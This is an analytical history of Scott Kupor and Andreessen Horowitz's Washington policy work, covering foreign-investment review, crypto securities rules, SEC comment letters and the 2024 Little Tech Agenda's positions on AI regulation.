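# Scott Kupor, Andreessen Horowitz's Washington Policy Operation and the Little Tech Agenda

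## Kupor and the firm's first policy work, 2009 to 2018

Scott Kupor is an American venture capital executive who has run the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, since July 2025. Before that he worked at Andreessen Horowitz, a California venture capital firm usually called a16z, where he was the first employee. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm in 2009. In July 2024 they published the "Little Tech Agenda", which argues that government policy, including the regulation of AI and cryptocurrency, favors large established companies over startups, which the firm calls "Little Tech". By then a16z had been doing policy work for nine years, and Kupor had first testified to Congress for the venture industry eight years earlier. His contribution to the agenda has to be judged by what he himself said and did, not by those dates alone, because the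 firm hired other people to do its policy work and the founders published the agenda under their own names.

### What a venture firm does

A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young private companies. The money comes from limited partners, such as pension plans, university endowments and wealthy families. General partners run the fund and choose the companies. A fund lasts about a decade, and most of the companies in it fail, as Kupor told senators in 2018 (*Written Testimony of Scott Kupor*).

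The firm charges its limited partners an annual management fee, by convention about 2 percent of the money they have committed, which pays for salaries and offices. It also keeps carried interest, a share of the fund's profits that is by convention about 20 percent. If a $100 million fund returns $300 million, the general partners keep roughly $40 million of the gain. The gain arrives only at an "exit", when another company buys the startup or the startup sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Most of what venture investors want from Washington follows from how they make money. They care how the tax code treats carried interest, how hard it is to go public, who may put money into a fund, and whether a startup's business is legal.

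Kupor studied public policy at Stanford, took a law degree there in 1996, and advised software companies on financing and mergers at Credit Suisse First Boston and Lehman Brothers, according to *Scott Kupor*, a short biography from the corporate directors' association NACD. In 1999 he joined Loudcloud, a cloud computing company that Andreessen and Horowitz had co-founded. He stayed when it became the software company Opsware, and became an executive at Hewlett-Packard after it bought Opsware in 2007. At a16z, according to an undated biography from the firm, he was "responsible for all operational aspects of running the firm".

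### The policy group of 2015

In April 2015 a16z announced its "first-ever operating group for policy and regulatory affairs" and put Ted Ullyot in charge. Ullyot had been Facebook's general counsel from 2008 to 2013, and before that worked in George W. Bush's White House and Justice Department. The firm had a business reason to want him. Primack (2015), in *Facebook's former top lawyer joins Andreessen Horowitz*, described the firm's portfolio as full of legal minefields and named the ride-hailing company Lyft, the bitcoin company Coinbase and the drone company Airware.

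Ullyot gave a broader explanation in a 2015 interview on the firm's website, *When Software Eats the Physical World, Startups Bump Up Against Regulations*. He conceded that law has always lagged behind technology, but thought smartphones and social networks could now carry a new service from early adopters to ordinary users almost overnight. As a result, he said, startups ran into existing rules earlier and more often, and some of the businesses and agencies on the other side, such as car dealers and taxi commissions, had never faced anything like it.

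He also described how regulatory capture, the bending of laws or regulators to serve the industry they govern, works in practice. In his example, hotels facing a new competitor that lets people rent out their homes remind city inspectors, whom they have known for years, that visitors need safe rooms with properly placed fire escapes. They then suggest that the inspectors look at what the competitor is doing. Ullyot distinguished this from cruder back-scratching, in which incumbents ask old friends in office to keep a rival out. He thought the polite version was harder to compete with, because the incumbent only confirms a worry the regulator already has.

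Ullyot's example is a good one, though it may support his point less clearly than he wanted. Fire escapes matter whoever brings them up, and a regulator can't tell from the hotels' motive whether the rented rooms are safe. a16z also had a stake in the dispute, because it had invested in Airbnb. And the remedy Ullyot proposed looks a lot like the practice he was describing. He wanted to meet officials before the firm had anything to ask for, introduce them to its startups, and build relationships that would last through many disputes. He also wanted to find sympathetic governors and state attorneys general, so that a company facing fifty state regulators would know where to start.

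Ullyot insisted that this was "not a lobbying role", and Primack reported that Ullyot would not register as a lobbyist but would act as an outside adviser to portfolio companies. The role does not seem to have been lobbying in the narrow sense, but its purpose was still to change how officials treated companies that a16z partly owned.

In *Q&A*, an interview for *Fortune* (Roberts, 2015), Ullyot called on regulators to show "regulatory humility" by letting a new technology play out unless they can point to a genuine, clear risk. This puts the burden of proof on officials to show danger before acting, rather than on companies to show safety before selling. The principle does not specify how clear the risk must be, and most of the disagreement is about this, because some harms become clear only once a product is in wide use. He did not object to every new obligation. Asked about Lyft and the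 grocery-delivery company Instacart, both under attack over their use of contractors, he spoke of a pooled fund that companies would pay into for workers' benefits, and said that settling the issue through class-action lawsuits would be the worst result.

Neither Ullyot nor the two *Fortune* writers mentioned Kupor. The phrase "regulatory humility" and the hotel example are Ullyot's. a16z called the new team an operating group, and Kupor ran operations, so it is a reasonable guess that Ullyot's group came under him. But the biography that says Kupor ran operations is undated, and the 2015 accounts don't show whom Ullyot reported to or whether Kupor was involved in hiring him.

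### Kupor as the industry's spokesman

Kupor's own policy record begins on July 14, 2016, when he testified to the Senate Small Business Committee as chair-elect of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade group. His *Statement of Scott Kupor* (2016) covered six areas: taxes, IPOs, talent and immigration, regulation, government procurement, and federal research funding. Its theme was foreign competition. He told the committee that the US share of the world's venture capital had fallen from 90 percent to 54 percent in about twenty years, and that other countries had changed their laws to attract startups while America had grown complacent.

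His comments on regulation contain an early form of the 2024 argument. He said large incumbents "are skilled at navigating the morass of federal rules", while onerous requirements can kill a startup. The example he gave there was local, not federal. Uber and Lyft had stopped operating in Austin, Texas, which he blamed on the regulatory environment without describing the disputed rule or the reasons for it. His opening paragraph disclosed that a16z had invested in Lyft.

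He had a stronger example in the tax part of the statement. Congress had limited the use of a purchased company's past losses to stop large corporations from buying failing firms merely to shelter their own income from tax. Startups normally lose money for years, and the same limit can hurt them when they are acquired, or sometimes when they raise another round of funding. This complaint differs from Ullyot's because a rule aimed at large companies can hurt small ones without any regulatory capture by incumbents.

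Kupor chaired the NVCA from May 2017 to May 2018. In June 2017 he spoke to an advisory committee of the Securities and Exchange Commission about the falling number of IPOs, testimony that a16z later published as *On Capital Formation, Smaller Companies, and IPOs* (2019). The slides for NVCA's *Strategic Operations and Policy Summit* (2017) set out the association's priorities that year. It wanted capital gains treatment for carried interest, easier access to research tax credits for startups, and lighter rules for companies going public. After consulting the board that Kupor chaired, it had also joined a lawsuit against the Trump administration over the delay of a rule meant to help foreign entrepreneurs. There was one slide on where initial coin offerings, a way of raising money by selling crypto tokens, were heading, and none on AI.

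One slide suggests how small the venture industry's own lobbyists thought its presence in Washington was at the time. It lists nine technology companies and nine technology trade associations, but only two names under the heading for groups representing venture capitalists, the NVCA and the firm Kleiner Perkins. a16z is not listed, although it had hired Ullyot two and a half years earlier.

When Kupor stepped down as chair, the association's president, Bobby Franklin, credited him in NVCA's *Borisy Will Serve as 2018-2019 Chair* (2018) with helping to advance tax reform and capital markets reform. Trade groups routinely thank departing chairs, so this is weak evidence of his personal role. His testimony on foreign investment is much better evidence, because his requests can be compared with the law that followed.

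### The foreign-investment bill

In November 2017 Senators John Cornyn and Dianne Feinstein introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, or FIRRMA. The bill would widen the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. CFIUS dealt mainly with purchases that gave a foreigner control, and Cornyn argued that Chinese investors were avoiding its review by taking minority stakes in young technology companies. According to the hearing record, the Senate Banking Committee's *CFIUS Reform* (2019), much of the impetus for the bill came from a study for DIUx, the Pentagon's outreach unit for startups. Kupor had praised the unit to Congress eighteen months earlier.

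Kupor testified on January 18, 2018, and began with how a fund treats its investors. Limited partners, foreign or American, sign an agreement that entitles them to a defined share of the returns and to regular financial reports. They have no vote on investments. They learn only what the general partners choose to tell them about portfolio companies, and they must keep it confidential. The general partners often sit on the startups' boards, where they owe the companies a duty of confidentiality, and they would hurt their own investment by leaking a company's technology. Kupor argued that a Chinese limited partner in an American fund therefore receives financial returns but not trade secrets.

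His complaint was that the bill did not clearly protect this arrangement. The text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2017), extended review to any investment "other than passive investment" by a foreign person in a critical technology company. To count as passive, the investment could not give the foreigner any of the following:

- access to nonpublic technical information
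- access to nontechnical information that was not available to all investors
- a seat or observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate someone to one
- any involvement in substantive decisions, other than by voting shares

The investor also could not have a parallel strategic partnership with the company, and CFIUS could add further conditions by regulation. Under a separate clause, a stake would not count as passive just because it was small.

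To Kupor, the bill seemed written for foreigners who buy shares in a company directly, and it did not address those who invest in an American fund that then buys the shares. A cautious fund might conclude that its foreign limited partners made the fund itself a "foreign person", and file with CFIUS before every deal. Startups often close a funding round in weeks or days, but practitioners had told Kupor that clearance could take four months or more. A fund also could not settle the question in advance, because most of the companies it will back do not exist when it raises its money.

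The other problem concerned foreign corporations investing alongside American funds. Kupor imagined a startup selling 20 percent of itself for $50 million, with a foreign corporation taking a quarter of the round and so ending up with 5 percent of the company. He said such an investor would not see sensitive information, but might file with CFIUS anyway out of caution, or be left out of the round because nobody wanted to wait for a review. This was the weaker half of his case, because what an investor sees depends on the rights it negotiates, and a 5 percent holder with a board seat can see a great deal. Christopher Padilla of IBM, who opposed other parts of the bill, told the same hearing that CFIUS should be able to review this kind of stake.

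Kupor estimated that Chinese limited partners supplied fewer than 5 percent of commitments to US venture funds. Limited partners had committed about $142 billion from 2014 to 2017, so his ceiling comes to roughly $7 billion. He said he based the estimate on his experience as a practitioner, because tracking the exact sources was "nearly impossible". He did have data on direct investment, which showed that 260 of 8,076 venture deals in 2017, or 3.2 percent, included at least one Chinese investor. Those rounds totaled $9.3 billion out of $84 billion, including the money from non-Chinese investors. Because a lead investor typically puts in half of a round, he estimated that the Chinese portion was at most $4.65 billion and probably well below that.

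These figures counter the fear that Chinese money was flooding the industry, but they do less to counter the fear that it was going to a few important companies. James Mulvenon, a specialist on Chinese technology who supported the bill, told the senators that his organization had been surprised by the extent of Chinese investment in early-stage AI and robotics startups. He also rejected the distinction Kupor relied on between private Chinese investors and the Chinese state, arguing that no company in China could refuse a government request for technology. Senator Doug Jones asked Kupor whether he knew of deals that had fallen through because of the prospect of a CFIUS review. Kupor said he knew of none in venture capital, but he worried about what the new wording might do.

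Kupor asked for three changes:

1. The law should state that an American fund does not fall under review, or become a foreign person, merely because it has foreign limited partners.
2. It should exempt small stakes held by foreign corporations and loosen the test for passive investment, in particular the part about nontechnical information.
3. It should let CFIUS exempt more friendly countries than those with a mutual defense treaty. (The bill already allowed CFIUS to use any other criteria it thought appropriate, so this was a modest request.)

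He did not ask senators to drop the bill, and told them he was comfortable with its broader aims.

Senator Pat Toomey worried that powerful incumbents might use CFIUS to stop smaller rivals from raising capital, and asked whether the bill had enough safeguards. His concern was almost identical to the later Little Tech argument, and he raised it with Kupor, then the head of the venture lobby. Padilla, who was speaking for one of the largest incumbents in technology, answered that he had seen such attempts while in government. Kupor returned to an earlier question of Toomey's and talked about engineers following capital abroad. One answer given under a five-minute limit is weak evidence, but Kupor's case in 2018 rested on foreign competition and unclear drafting, and he hardly mentioned incumbents.

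FIRRMA became law on August 13, 2018. The law firm Cooley explained that it extended review to minority stakes of the kind venture investors take, where those stakes bring access to management or technical know-how. On funds, though, the industry got most of what Kupor had requested. The current rule, eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*, lets a foreign limited partner sit on a fund's advisory board without triggering review, provided that a non-foreign general partner alone manages the fund and the limited partner has no control over it and no access to material nonpublic technical information. These conditions closely resemble the ordinary fund Kupor described in his testimony.

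Kupor had less success on small stakes. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Publishes Final Regulations to Implement CFIUS Reform Legislation (FIRRMA)* (2020) lists what brings a noncontrolling investment under review: a board or observer seat, access to material nonpublic technical information, or involvement in the company's decisions. The list omits the nontechnical information that Kupor objected to, but "any investment" that carries one of those rights is still covered, regardless of its size.

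Kupor's contribution is hard to separate from the work of the people around him. NVCA's *CFIUS Member Update* (2018) describes regular meetings with the bill's authors and a package of proposed changes, and names his testimony as one part of the effort. The association also had professional lobbyists, including Justin Field, who had once worked for Senator Robert Menendez. Menendez praised Field to Kupor at the start of his questions at the January hearing. A law-firm summary on JD Supra attributes the exemptions for funds to "sustained industry engagement". Kupor was the public voice of a successful campaign, and probably a useful one, since he could explain from experience how a fund works.

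Kupor was also speaking for both the NVCA and a16z. He testified as chair of the NVCA and told the senators so, but he introduced himself as managing partner of a $7 billion firm and drew his evidence from that job. He also mentioned that the funds he managed had foreign limited partners, so a16z stood to gain from the clarification he wanted. In June 2019 the firm published the testimony on its website as *On CFIUS Reform* (2019), with an editor's note that also advertised Kupor's new book on venture capital.

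## Crypto rules and the hiring of a lobbying staff, 2018 to 2023

On March 28, 2018, ten weeks after the foreign-investment hearing and while he still chaired the NVCA, Kupor went to the SEC to discuss crypto. a16z had been investing in crypto since 2013, and the SEC had begun to treat most newly issued tokens as securities. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Silicon Valley Is Into Bitcoin. It Wants to Keep Washington Out*, he came with a16z's general counsel, Ryan Ward, two people from the venture firm Union Square Ventures, lawyers from three law firms and an NVCA lobbyist. They met top officials of the Division of Corporation Finance, which handles token sales, and staff from some commissioners' offices.

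### When a token is a security

A crypto token is a unit of digital property recorded on a blockchain, a database that many computers keep jointly. Startups sold tokens to fund software they were still building, and usually intended the tokens to serve as money inside that software. Popper (2018) reported in *The New York Times* that entrepreneurs had raised more than $6 billion this way in a year.

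The SEC generally decides whether such a sale involves a security by applying a four-part test from a 1946 Supreme Court case, *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, as Parker (2021) explained to a House panel. A deal is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. Howey's customers bought strips of orange grove and left the farming to the seller. Someone who buys a token before the network exists is in much the same position, because the token is worthless unless the startup builds the network. The test is harder to apply once the network is running and people spend tokens within it.

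A startup that sells a security must either register the sale, which means publishing financial statements and a detailed account of the business, or find an exemption. Rosenblum (2018) told Congress two weeks before the SEC meeting that most American token sales used an exemption and were limited to accredited investors, whom the law considers wealthy or expert enough to do without those disclosures.

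Kupor's group wanted a "safe harbor", a rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions. Under the proposal that Popper obtained, a token would generally escape securities law once it reached either "full decentralization" or "full functionality". A network could count as decentralized when the token's creator could no longer unilaterally change how the tokens worked. A token was functional when people could use it for its intended purpose and it was more than a speculative investment. Startups could then sell tokens to anyone without the usual disclosures, though the group accepted that the SEC could still act against fraud.

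The "or" meant that a startup could keep complete control of its network and still qualify because the network worked, even if buyers were counting on the startup's engineers to push the price up. The Howey test checks for that kind of reliance.

The Journal reported that SEC officials were privately skeptical and leaned toward a narrower exemption, for sales that capped each investor's purchase and barred resale at a profit. The SEC did not adopt the group's safe harbor. The industry did better on ether, the second most widely used token, which the group had called too decentralized to be a security. In June 2018 Bill Hinman, who ran the Division of Corporation Finance, said in a speech that ether was not a security. His reasoning resembled the group's decentralization test, but his speech did not set a rule, and neither newspaper's account shows that the March meeting changed his mind.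 Three years later Hinman became an adviser to a16z.

### Kupor on protecting small investors

Four days after that speech, Kupor (2018), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap for Individual (Retail) Crypto Investors*, considered whether a gap is left when a token stops being a security and its buyers lose the protection of securities law. "The answer is no," he wrote, and he made the case by dividing a network's life into stages.

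Kupor agreed that token sales before a network launches are probably securities and that the SEC should police them. Buyers at that stage may have only a white paper to go on, and they have nowhere to sell if the project fails. In his view, once a network is mature and decentralized, its token is a commodity like bitcoin, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) can pursue fraud and market manipulation. Other networks fall between these stages because they work but are still young and perhaps still under their founders' control. Kupor conceded "a potential gap in regulation" for them, which is hard to reconcile with his opening answer. The "full functionality" test would have exempted these networks' tokens.

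He proposed to fill the gap with two rules from the stock market. A lock-up would bar insiders and large early investors from selling for a set period, usually six months after an IPO in the stock market. A "dribble" rule would then limit how much they could sell in any three months. Both rules address the risk that insiders will sell their tokens when they know of bad news and buyers don't. Startups could write the limits into the tokens' code, which would enforce them automatically. The proposal was a concession, since a16z was itself a large early investor and would have to wait to sell.

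The waiting period was still only part of the protection a shareholder gets. An IPO involves both a lock-up and a registration statement, and Kupor himself described registration as the means of reducing insiders' advantage. He kept the waiting period in his version but did not say who would make the startup disclose anything. The CFTC's power over fraud does not replace required disclosure, because it mostly helps after someone has cheated.

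A month later Kupor testified to the House Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC. His *Testimony to House Agriculture Committee* (2018) described networks that a community of participants, rather than a "centralized corporation", would own and operate. Representative Collin Peterson, the committee's senior Democrat and an accountant, worried that regular investors would "lose their shirts" and cited a study that found over 80 percent of initial coin offerings were scams, according to the committee's hearing record, *Cryptocurrencies* (2018). Kupor's lock-ups would do little to stop scams, although his view that sales before launch belong under the SEC would put many of them under its oversight.

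By 2021 his emphasis had changed. On May 24 he testified to a House subcommittee on going public, mostly about IPOs and shell companies that raise money and then look for a business to buy. Near the end of his written statement, *On Going Public*, Kupor (2021) complained that the SEC had issued no clear guidelines for tokens and had concentrated on punishing bad actors. He called the enforcement laudable but thought it left honest developers guessing. He endorsed two bills, the Token Taxonomy Act and the Eliminate Barriers to Innovation Act, and suggested that blockchain projects could be a market-based answer to concentration in technology and finance. This was the closest he came in these years to the later Little Tech theme, but he was promoting a technology that might weaken incumbents rather than accusing them of shaping the rules.

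The House Financial Services Committee's official transcript, *Going Public* (2021), records Kupor's answer to Representative Warren Davidson. Kupor said that institutions and wealthy people could pay lawyers to work out whether a token was a security, but "ordinary folks" could not, and so missed "a really important growth opportunity". CoinDesk's *a16z Tells Congress SEC Disadvantages Ordinary Folks From Token Investing* noted that his firm was betting hundreds of millions of dollars on blockchain projects. More buyers for tokens would benefit existing holders.

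He too readily blames vague rules for an effect the law intended. Small investors were shut out of most token sales because the SEC considered the tokens securities and the sellers had not registered them. Stating this clearly would still have kept them out. Crenshaw (2021), an SEC commissioner, replied to the wider industry complaint that October by pointing to the agency's report on the DAO, a venture that had raised $150 million in ether, and to a framework its staff had published afterwards. Gensler (2021), the SEC's chairman, who had testified at the same 2018 hearing as Kupor, thought many tokens might be unregistered securities, sold without required disclosures and open to price manipulation.

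Kupor's point about the middle of a network's life was better, because Hinman's phrase "sufficiently decentralized" gave developers no date or threshold at which a token would stop being a security. Even so, Kupor's two texts take different positions. In 2018 he thought crypto fitted "neatly into much of the existing regulatory frameworks", but in 2021 he wanted Congress and the SEC to build a new framework.

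### The specialists

While Kupor testified about crypto as one topic among several, a16z's crypto arm was hiring people to work on nothing else. In October 2020 it gave regulatory outreach to Anthony Albanese, who came from the New York Stock Exchange. a16z's *Crypto Fund III* (2021), which announced a $2.2 billion fund that June, promoted him to chief operating officer of the crypto team and introduced several former officials. Others followed over the next eighteen months:

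- Tomicah Tillemann, once an adviser to Joe Biden and a speechwriter for Hillary Clinton, became global head of policy in June 2021. Hinman and Brent McIntosh, a former Treasury under secretary, joined as advisory partners.
- Jai Ramaswamy became chief regulatory officer in October 2021. He had led the Justice Department's money-laundering section and then worked in compliance at banks and at Celo, a crypto project in a16z's portfolio. a16z's *Jai Ramaswamy* (2021) gave him regulatory work inside the crypto funds as well as with portfolio companies and regulators.
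- Michele Korver, a former federal prosecutor who advised the Treasury's financial-crimes unit on digital currency, became head of regulatory in March 2022, according to The Block's *Andreessen Horowitz appoints Treasury official as head of regulatory* (2022).
- Brian Quintenz, a former CFTC commissioner, had been an adviser since 2021. He took over the policy team full-time in December 2022, as a16z's *Brian Quintenz* records.

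Nearly all of them knew regulators, but the crypto arm still lacked someone who knew how Congress writes a bill. In November 2022 it hired Collin McCune as head of government affairs. McCune had been Republican deputy staff director of the House Financial Services Committee under Representative Patrick McHenry (Schwartz 2022, *Unlike Washington, Andreessen Horowitz has a plan to push forward crypto legislation*). In a16z's announcement of the hire, *Collin McCune*, Albanese called knowledge of the legislative process "essential".

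McCune's job then grew beyond crypto. An undated biography on the firm's website says he "oversees the firm's political and policy strategy", and Fortune's *Former House Financial Services Chair Patrick McHenry joins crypto firm Ondo Finance* (2025) describes him as head of government affairs for a16z as a whole. By then McHenry had taken a role at a16z too. The lobbying register shows the same expansion. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)* reproduces two registrations. One covers only securities, commodities and digital-asset law, and the other adds drug regulation, Medicare and "Artificial Intelligence legislation". The named lobbyists are McCune and Colin Rom, a former adviser at the Food and Drug Administration. Ullyot, by contrast, had insisted in 2015 that his job was not lobbying.

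Kupor's absence from the lobbying register is only weak evidence that he did not direct this work. The law requires registration only of people who spend a substantial part of their time for a client on lobbying, and it doesn't count testimony to Congress as lobbying. The crypto arm also had its own chief operating officer, who announced McCune's hiring, and this is a stronger reason to doubt that Kupor was in charge. The guess that policy staff reported to Kupor because he ran the firm's operations is weaker for 2022 than for 2015.

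### Two letters to the SEC

In 2023 the SEC proposed two rules that would have bound a16z directly because the firm is a registered investment adviser. Anyone may file a comment letter on a proposed rule, and the agency must address serious objections or risk losing in court. The firm wrote both of its letters with a court in mind, repeatedly charging that the SEC had not studied costs and alternatives as the law requires.

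The custody proposal, from February 2023, would have made advisers keep all client assets, including crypto, with a "qualified custodian" such as a bank. The custodian would have had to cover losses caused by its own negligence. Advisers could have held certain private securities and physical assets themselves if no custodian could, but not crypto. On May 5 a16z (2023) objected that many tokens have to leave custody to be useful, for example when an owner votes on changes to a network or "stakes" tokens, which means locking them up to help verify transactions in return for a payment. The firm also doubted that there were enough crypto custodians, or enough insurance for them to promise compensation. Since crypto exchanges were not qualified custodians, advisers would no longer have been able to trade on them and might have had to pay more to trade through a few market makers. The firm expected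 this to hurt smaller advisers most.

It asked the SEC to let advisers hold any asset for which they could find no suitable custodian, to drop the compensation requirement, and to allow trading on decentralized exchanges and on centralized ones that met security standards. The staking problem was real, but custody rules exist largely to stop the person managing the money from also holding it. The firm wanted a wider exception to that principle for an industry in which the exchange FTX had collapsed six months earlier with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. It answered that advisers using the exception would still have to recheck that no custodian was available, follow safeguarding procedures and undergo audits. Americans for Financial Reform's *Statement for the Record* (2023), filed with Congress the same month, instead credited regulators' use of existing tools with helping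 to protect many investors during the period.

Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, signed the letter with Scott Walker, the chief compliance officer, and Miles Jennings, general counsel of the crypto arm. In June, Ramaswamy and Walker met an SEC commissioner about another proposed rule, according to a memorandum by Lee (2023), *Meeting with Andreesen Horowitz (a16z)*. Kupor, who had attended the 2018 meeting, was not there.

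The other proposal concerned software that predicts or steers what investors do. Suppose a brokerage app learns which notifications make its customers trade, and the broker earns money on each trade. The SEC feared that such systems could put a firm's interests ahead of its customers' at great speed and scale. Brokers and advisers would have had to:

1. examine each use of the technology, including reasonably foreseeable uses, for conflicts of interest
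2. determine whether a conflict placed the firm's interest ahead of investors'
3. eliminate or neutralize the effect of any that did
4. keep written policies, review them every year, and keep records

In its reply of October 10, a16z (2023) first objected to the definition of a conflict. The definition covered any use of technology that took a firm's own interest into account at all, from AI models to simple spreadsheets, so firms would have to review harmless cases too. a16z also objected to the SEC's refusal to accept disclosure as a remedy. In 2019 the agency had told advisers that they could either eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully and obtain the client's informed consent, but it now argued that some systems were too complex to explain to customers. a16z replied that this was true only in some cases, which is a strong objection to a rule that treated spreadsheets and neural networks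 alike. It added that nobody could anticipate every output of a generative model.

Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that smaller AI companies already struggled to pay for computing power and data, while Amazon, Google and others designed their own chips and owned huge datasets. It argued that the rule would "likely entrench large AI firms even further in their positions of privilege" because testing for rare conflicts would be expensive and the rule made no allowance for a firm's size.

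a16z's evidence for this was weaker than its language. It cited research showing that large technology companies had advantages in AI, but it did not show that this rule would increase them. The duties fell on brokers and advisers, and AI developers would feel them only indirectly. For instance, customers could well demand assurances that a small supplier could not afford to give. The SEC acknowledged that its rule might raise barriers to entry and favor large firms, but it was discussing large financial firms, and a16z did not explain why the point would also apply to large AI firms. a16z also faulted the SEC for lacking a cost estimate but offered none of its own. It asked for withdrawal, further study, a narrower definition and exemptions for particular uses of AI, though a big bank could have used those exemptions as easily as a startup.

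Ramaswamy and Walker signed this nine months before it became the central argument of the Little Tech Agenda. They credited its principle to Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, by closing with a passage from his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he wrote that AI startups should neither receive government help nor face competitors protected by the government. They did not cite Kupor, although he had told senators in 2016 that incumbents were good at navigating federal rules.

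The SEC withdrew both proposed rules in June 2025, along with twelve others, under a new administration and a new chairman, Paul Atkins. In 2018 the Journal had named Atkins among the former regulators on the boards of crypto advocacy groups. The change of leadership explains the withdrawals at least as well as anything a16z wrote in 2023.

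## The Little Tech Agenda and its case about AI rules, 2024 to 2025

In October 2023 a16z's lawyers warned the SEC that an AI rule could entrench large companies. The firm's founders turned that warning into a political program on July 5, 2024, with *The Little Tech Agenda*. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the number one threat to startups and promised to fight for Little Tech "with all of our resources". Only the two founders signed the text, and they did not name Kupor, who was still a managing partner.

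### The text of July 2024

The founders judged politicians by their position on Little Tech, regardless of their party or their views on other issues. The firm would support those who supported Little Tech, oppose those who opposed it, and work in good faith with anyone who was sympathetic but had concerns.

The Little Tech Agenda argues that startups drive American technology, which in turn supports the economy and the military. In its account, a startup that wins its market becomes an incumbent and tries to "pull the rope ladder up" by seeking laws that newer companies can't satisfy. The result is a monopoly or cartel with no reason to improve. Productivity growth then falls, living standards stagnate, and politics becomes a fight over who gets what.

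The first half of this is plausible, and Ullyot's story about hotels and fire inspectors shows how it can happen. The founders offer much less support for the second half. They point out that productivity growth is lower than before the 1970s, but don't estimate how much of the decline comes from regulatory capture. They also call high prices in education, health care and housing "sure signs of regulatory capture". Economists have another explanation for education and health care, which is that both depend on skilled labor that is hard to automate, so they become more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. In housing, restrictive zoning mainly benefits existing homeowners rather than dominant companies.

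The founders then listed six complaints about the federal government:

- Agencies were using investigations, prosecutions and threats against new industries such as blockchain.
- Agencies were getting permission to do the same to AI.
- Agencies were pressing banks to drop startups and founders they disliked.
- Agencies were blocking large companies from buying startups.
- Defense and intelligence agencies favored big incumbents when they bought technology.
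- The government was proposing a tax on unrealized capital gains, meaning gains on assets the owner has not sold.

The second item is the agenda's only mention of AI regulation, and it gives no example. Only the complaint about defense purchasing plainly describes a government favoring incumbents. In the others, agencies or tax officials do things that startups and their investors dislike, and the founders don't show that an incumbent was behind those actions. The Biden administration's tax proposal, for instance, applied to people worth more than $100 million.

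Andreessen and Horowitz partly blamed their own industry, because startups "do not show up" in Washington as big companies do. That fairly described most startups, but a16z itself already had registered lobbyists.

Their proposals were broader than their complaints. They wanted to end protections for incumbents in health care, education and housing, rebuild American manufacturing around automation and AI, and bring new companies into defense. They also wanted environmental reform to allow more nuclear power, more high-skilled immigration, and a government-wide effort to help American technology companies abroad.

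### Filling in the AI part

The founders published their next major AI statement, *AI for Startups*, with Microsoft on November 1, 2024 (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Andreessen and Horowitz signed it with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. They asked for regulation that focuses on "the application and misuse of technology" and whose benefits exceed its costs, including costs to startups. They also asked for legal protection for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, for public pools of data, and for copyright law that lets machines learn from published work.

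Microsoft's signature is hard to reconcile with the agenda's claim that incumbents want regulation because it keeps competitors out, since Microsoft is one of the largest incumbents and was asking for less regulation. The claim fits 2023 better, when Microsoft endorsed licenses for the most capable models and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency to the Senate.

The firm's policy staff also trace their AI work to 2023. In a16z's September 2025 podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, McCune recalled a meeting at which powerful Biden officials expected only two or three companies to compete in AI and wanted to control them tightly. This is one side's account of a private meeting. Matt Perault, who became the firm's head of AI policy in November 2024, pointed to the voluntary safety commitments that a handful of companies had negotiated with the White House while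 future startups were not represented. The complaint is reasonable, although three of the first seven signers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, were young venture-backed companies.

Andreessen Horowitz is not always clear about which companies it means by Little Tech. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, told the White House that all the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from startups rather than Big Tech. On the podcast, though, Perault grouped OpenAI with Microsoft, Meta and Google as a giant that startups struggle to compete with. If OpenAI is a startup, small companies seem to be doing well at the frontier, but otherwise it can't be used as the best example of a startup making cutting-edge products.

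The March 2025 recommendations had three parts. The federal government, not the states, should lead in regulating the national market for AI models. Lawmakers should regulate harms, not model development. The government should also fund shared computing power, data and testing tools for startups and researchers, through a new National AI Competitiveness Institute.

a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* later expanded these into nine pillars, and is more willing to regulate than the slogan suggests. Children under 13 could use AI services only with a parent's consent, and companies would need protocols for users who talk about suicide. A federal technical office could test models for their usefulness in chemical, biological or nuclear attacks and for an ability to evade human control. Developers of base models would have to disclose who built a model, when they released it, what period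 its training data covers, what it is for, which languages it supports, and its terms of use.

That disclosure list leaves out dangerous capabilities and safety test results. Perault defended the omission in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, a podcast interview from mid-2025. He thought that forcing companies to speculate about future harm probably violated the First Amendment and would do little for consumers. A user who sees a chatbot's knowledge cutoff date, by contrast, can tell not to trust it about last night's basketball game. Perault is probably right about most consumers, but regulators and outside researchers could make good use of test results.

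The roadmap's argument about cyberattacks is weaker. The firm acknowledged that AI will let people with little skill attack critical infrastructure, but concluded that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" because it also helps defenders. This conclusion doesn't follow, because defenders may adopt the tools later than attackers do, and many of the hospitals and water utilities at risk have small security teams.

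### "Regulate use, not development"

The firm's central AI policy principle is that the law should punish people who do harm with AI, not regulate how models are built. Ramaswamy and his colleagues compared this to the law on computers, which does not dictate how to build one but forbids using one to hurt somebody. Perault complained on a16z's podcast that people hear "do not regulate development" and miss the other half, which he considers active enforcement of consumer protection, civil rights and criminal law.

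Perault's best example was a Colorado law that requires companies to determine whether they are using AI in a high-risk way and, if so, to carry out impact assessments to look for bias. He preferred an alternative introduced by state legislators, which simply confirmed that using AI to violate the anti-discrimination statute is illegal. He argued that a startup with no lawyer could follow such a rule and that it addresses the harm directly. But the rule only does so once someone has detected the discrimination. An applicant rejected by a hiring model usually can't see how it treated everyone else, and an impact assessment is one way to find out. Perault acknowledged to The Cognitive Revolution that such violations would be hard to spot and that agencies would need staff and technical knowledge to build cases.

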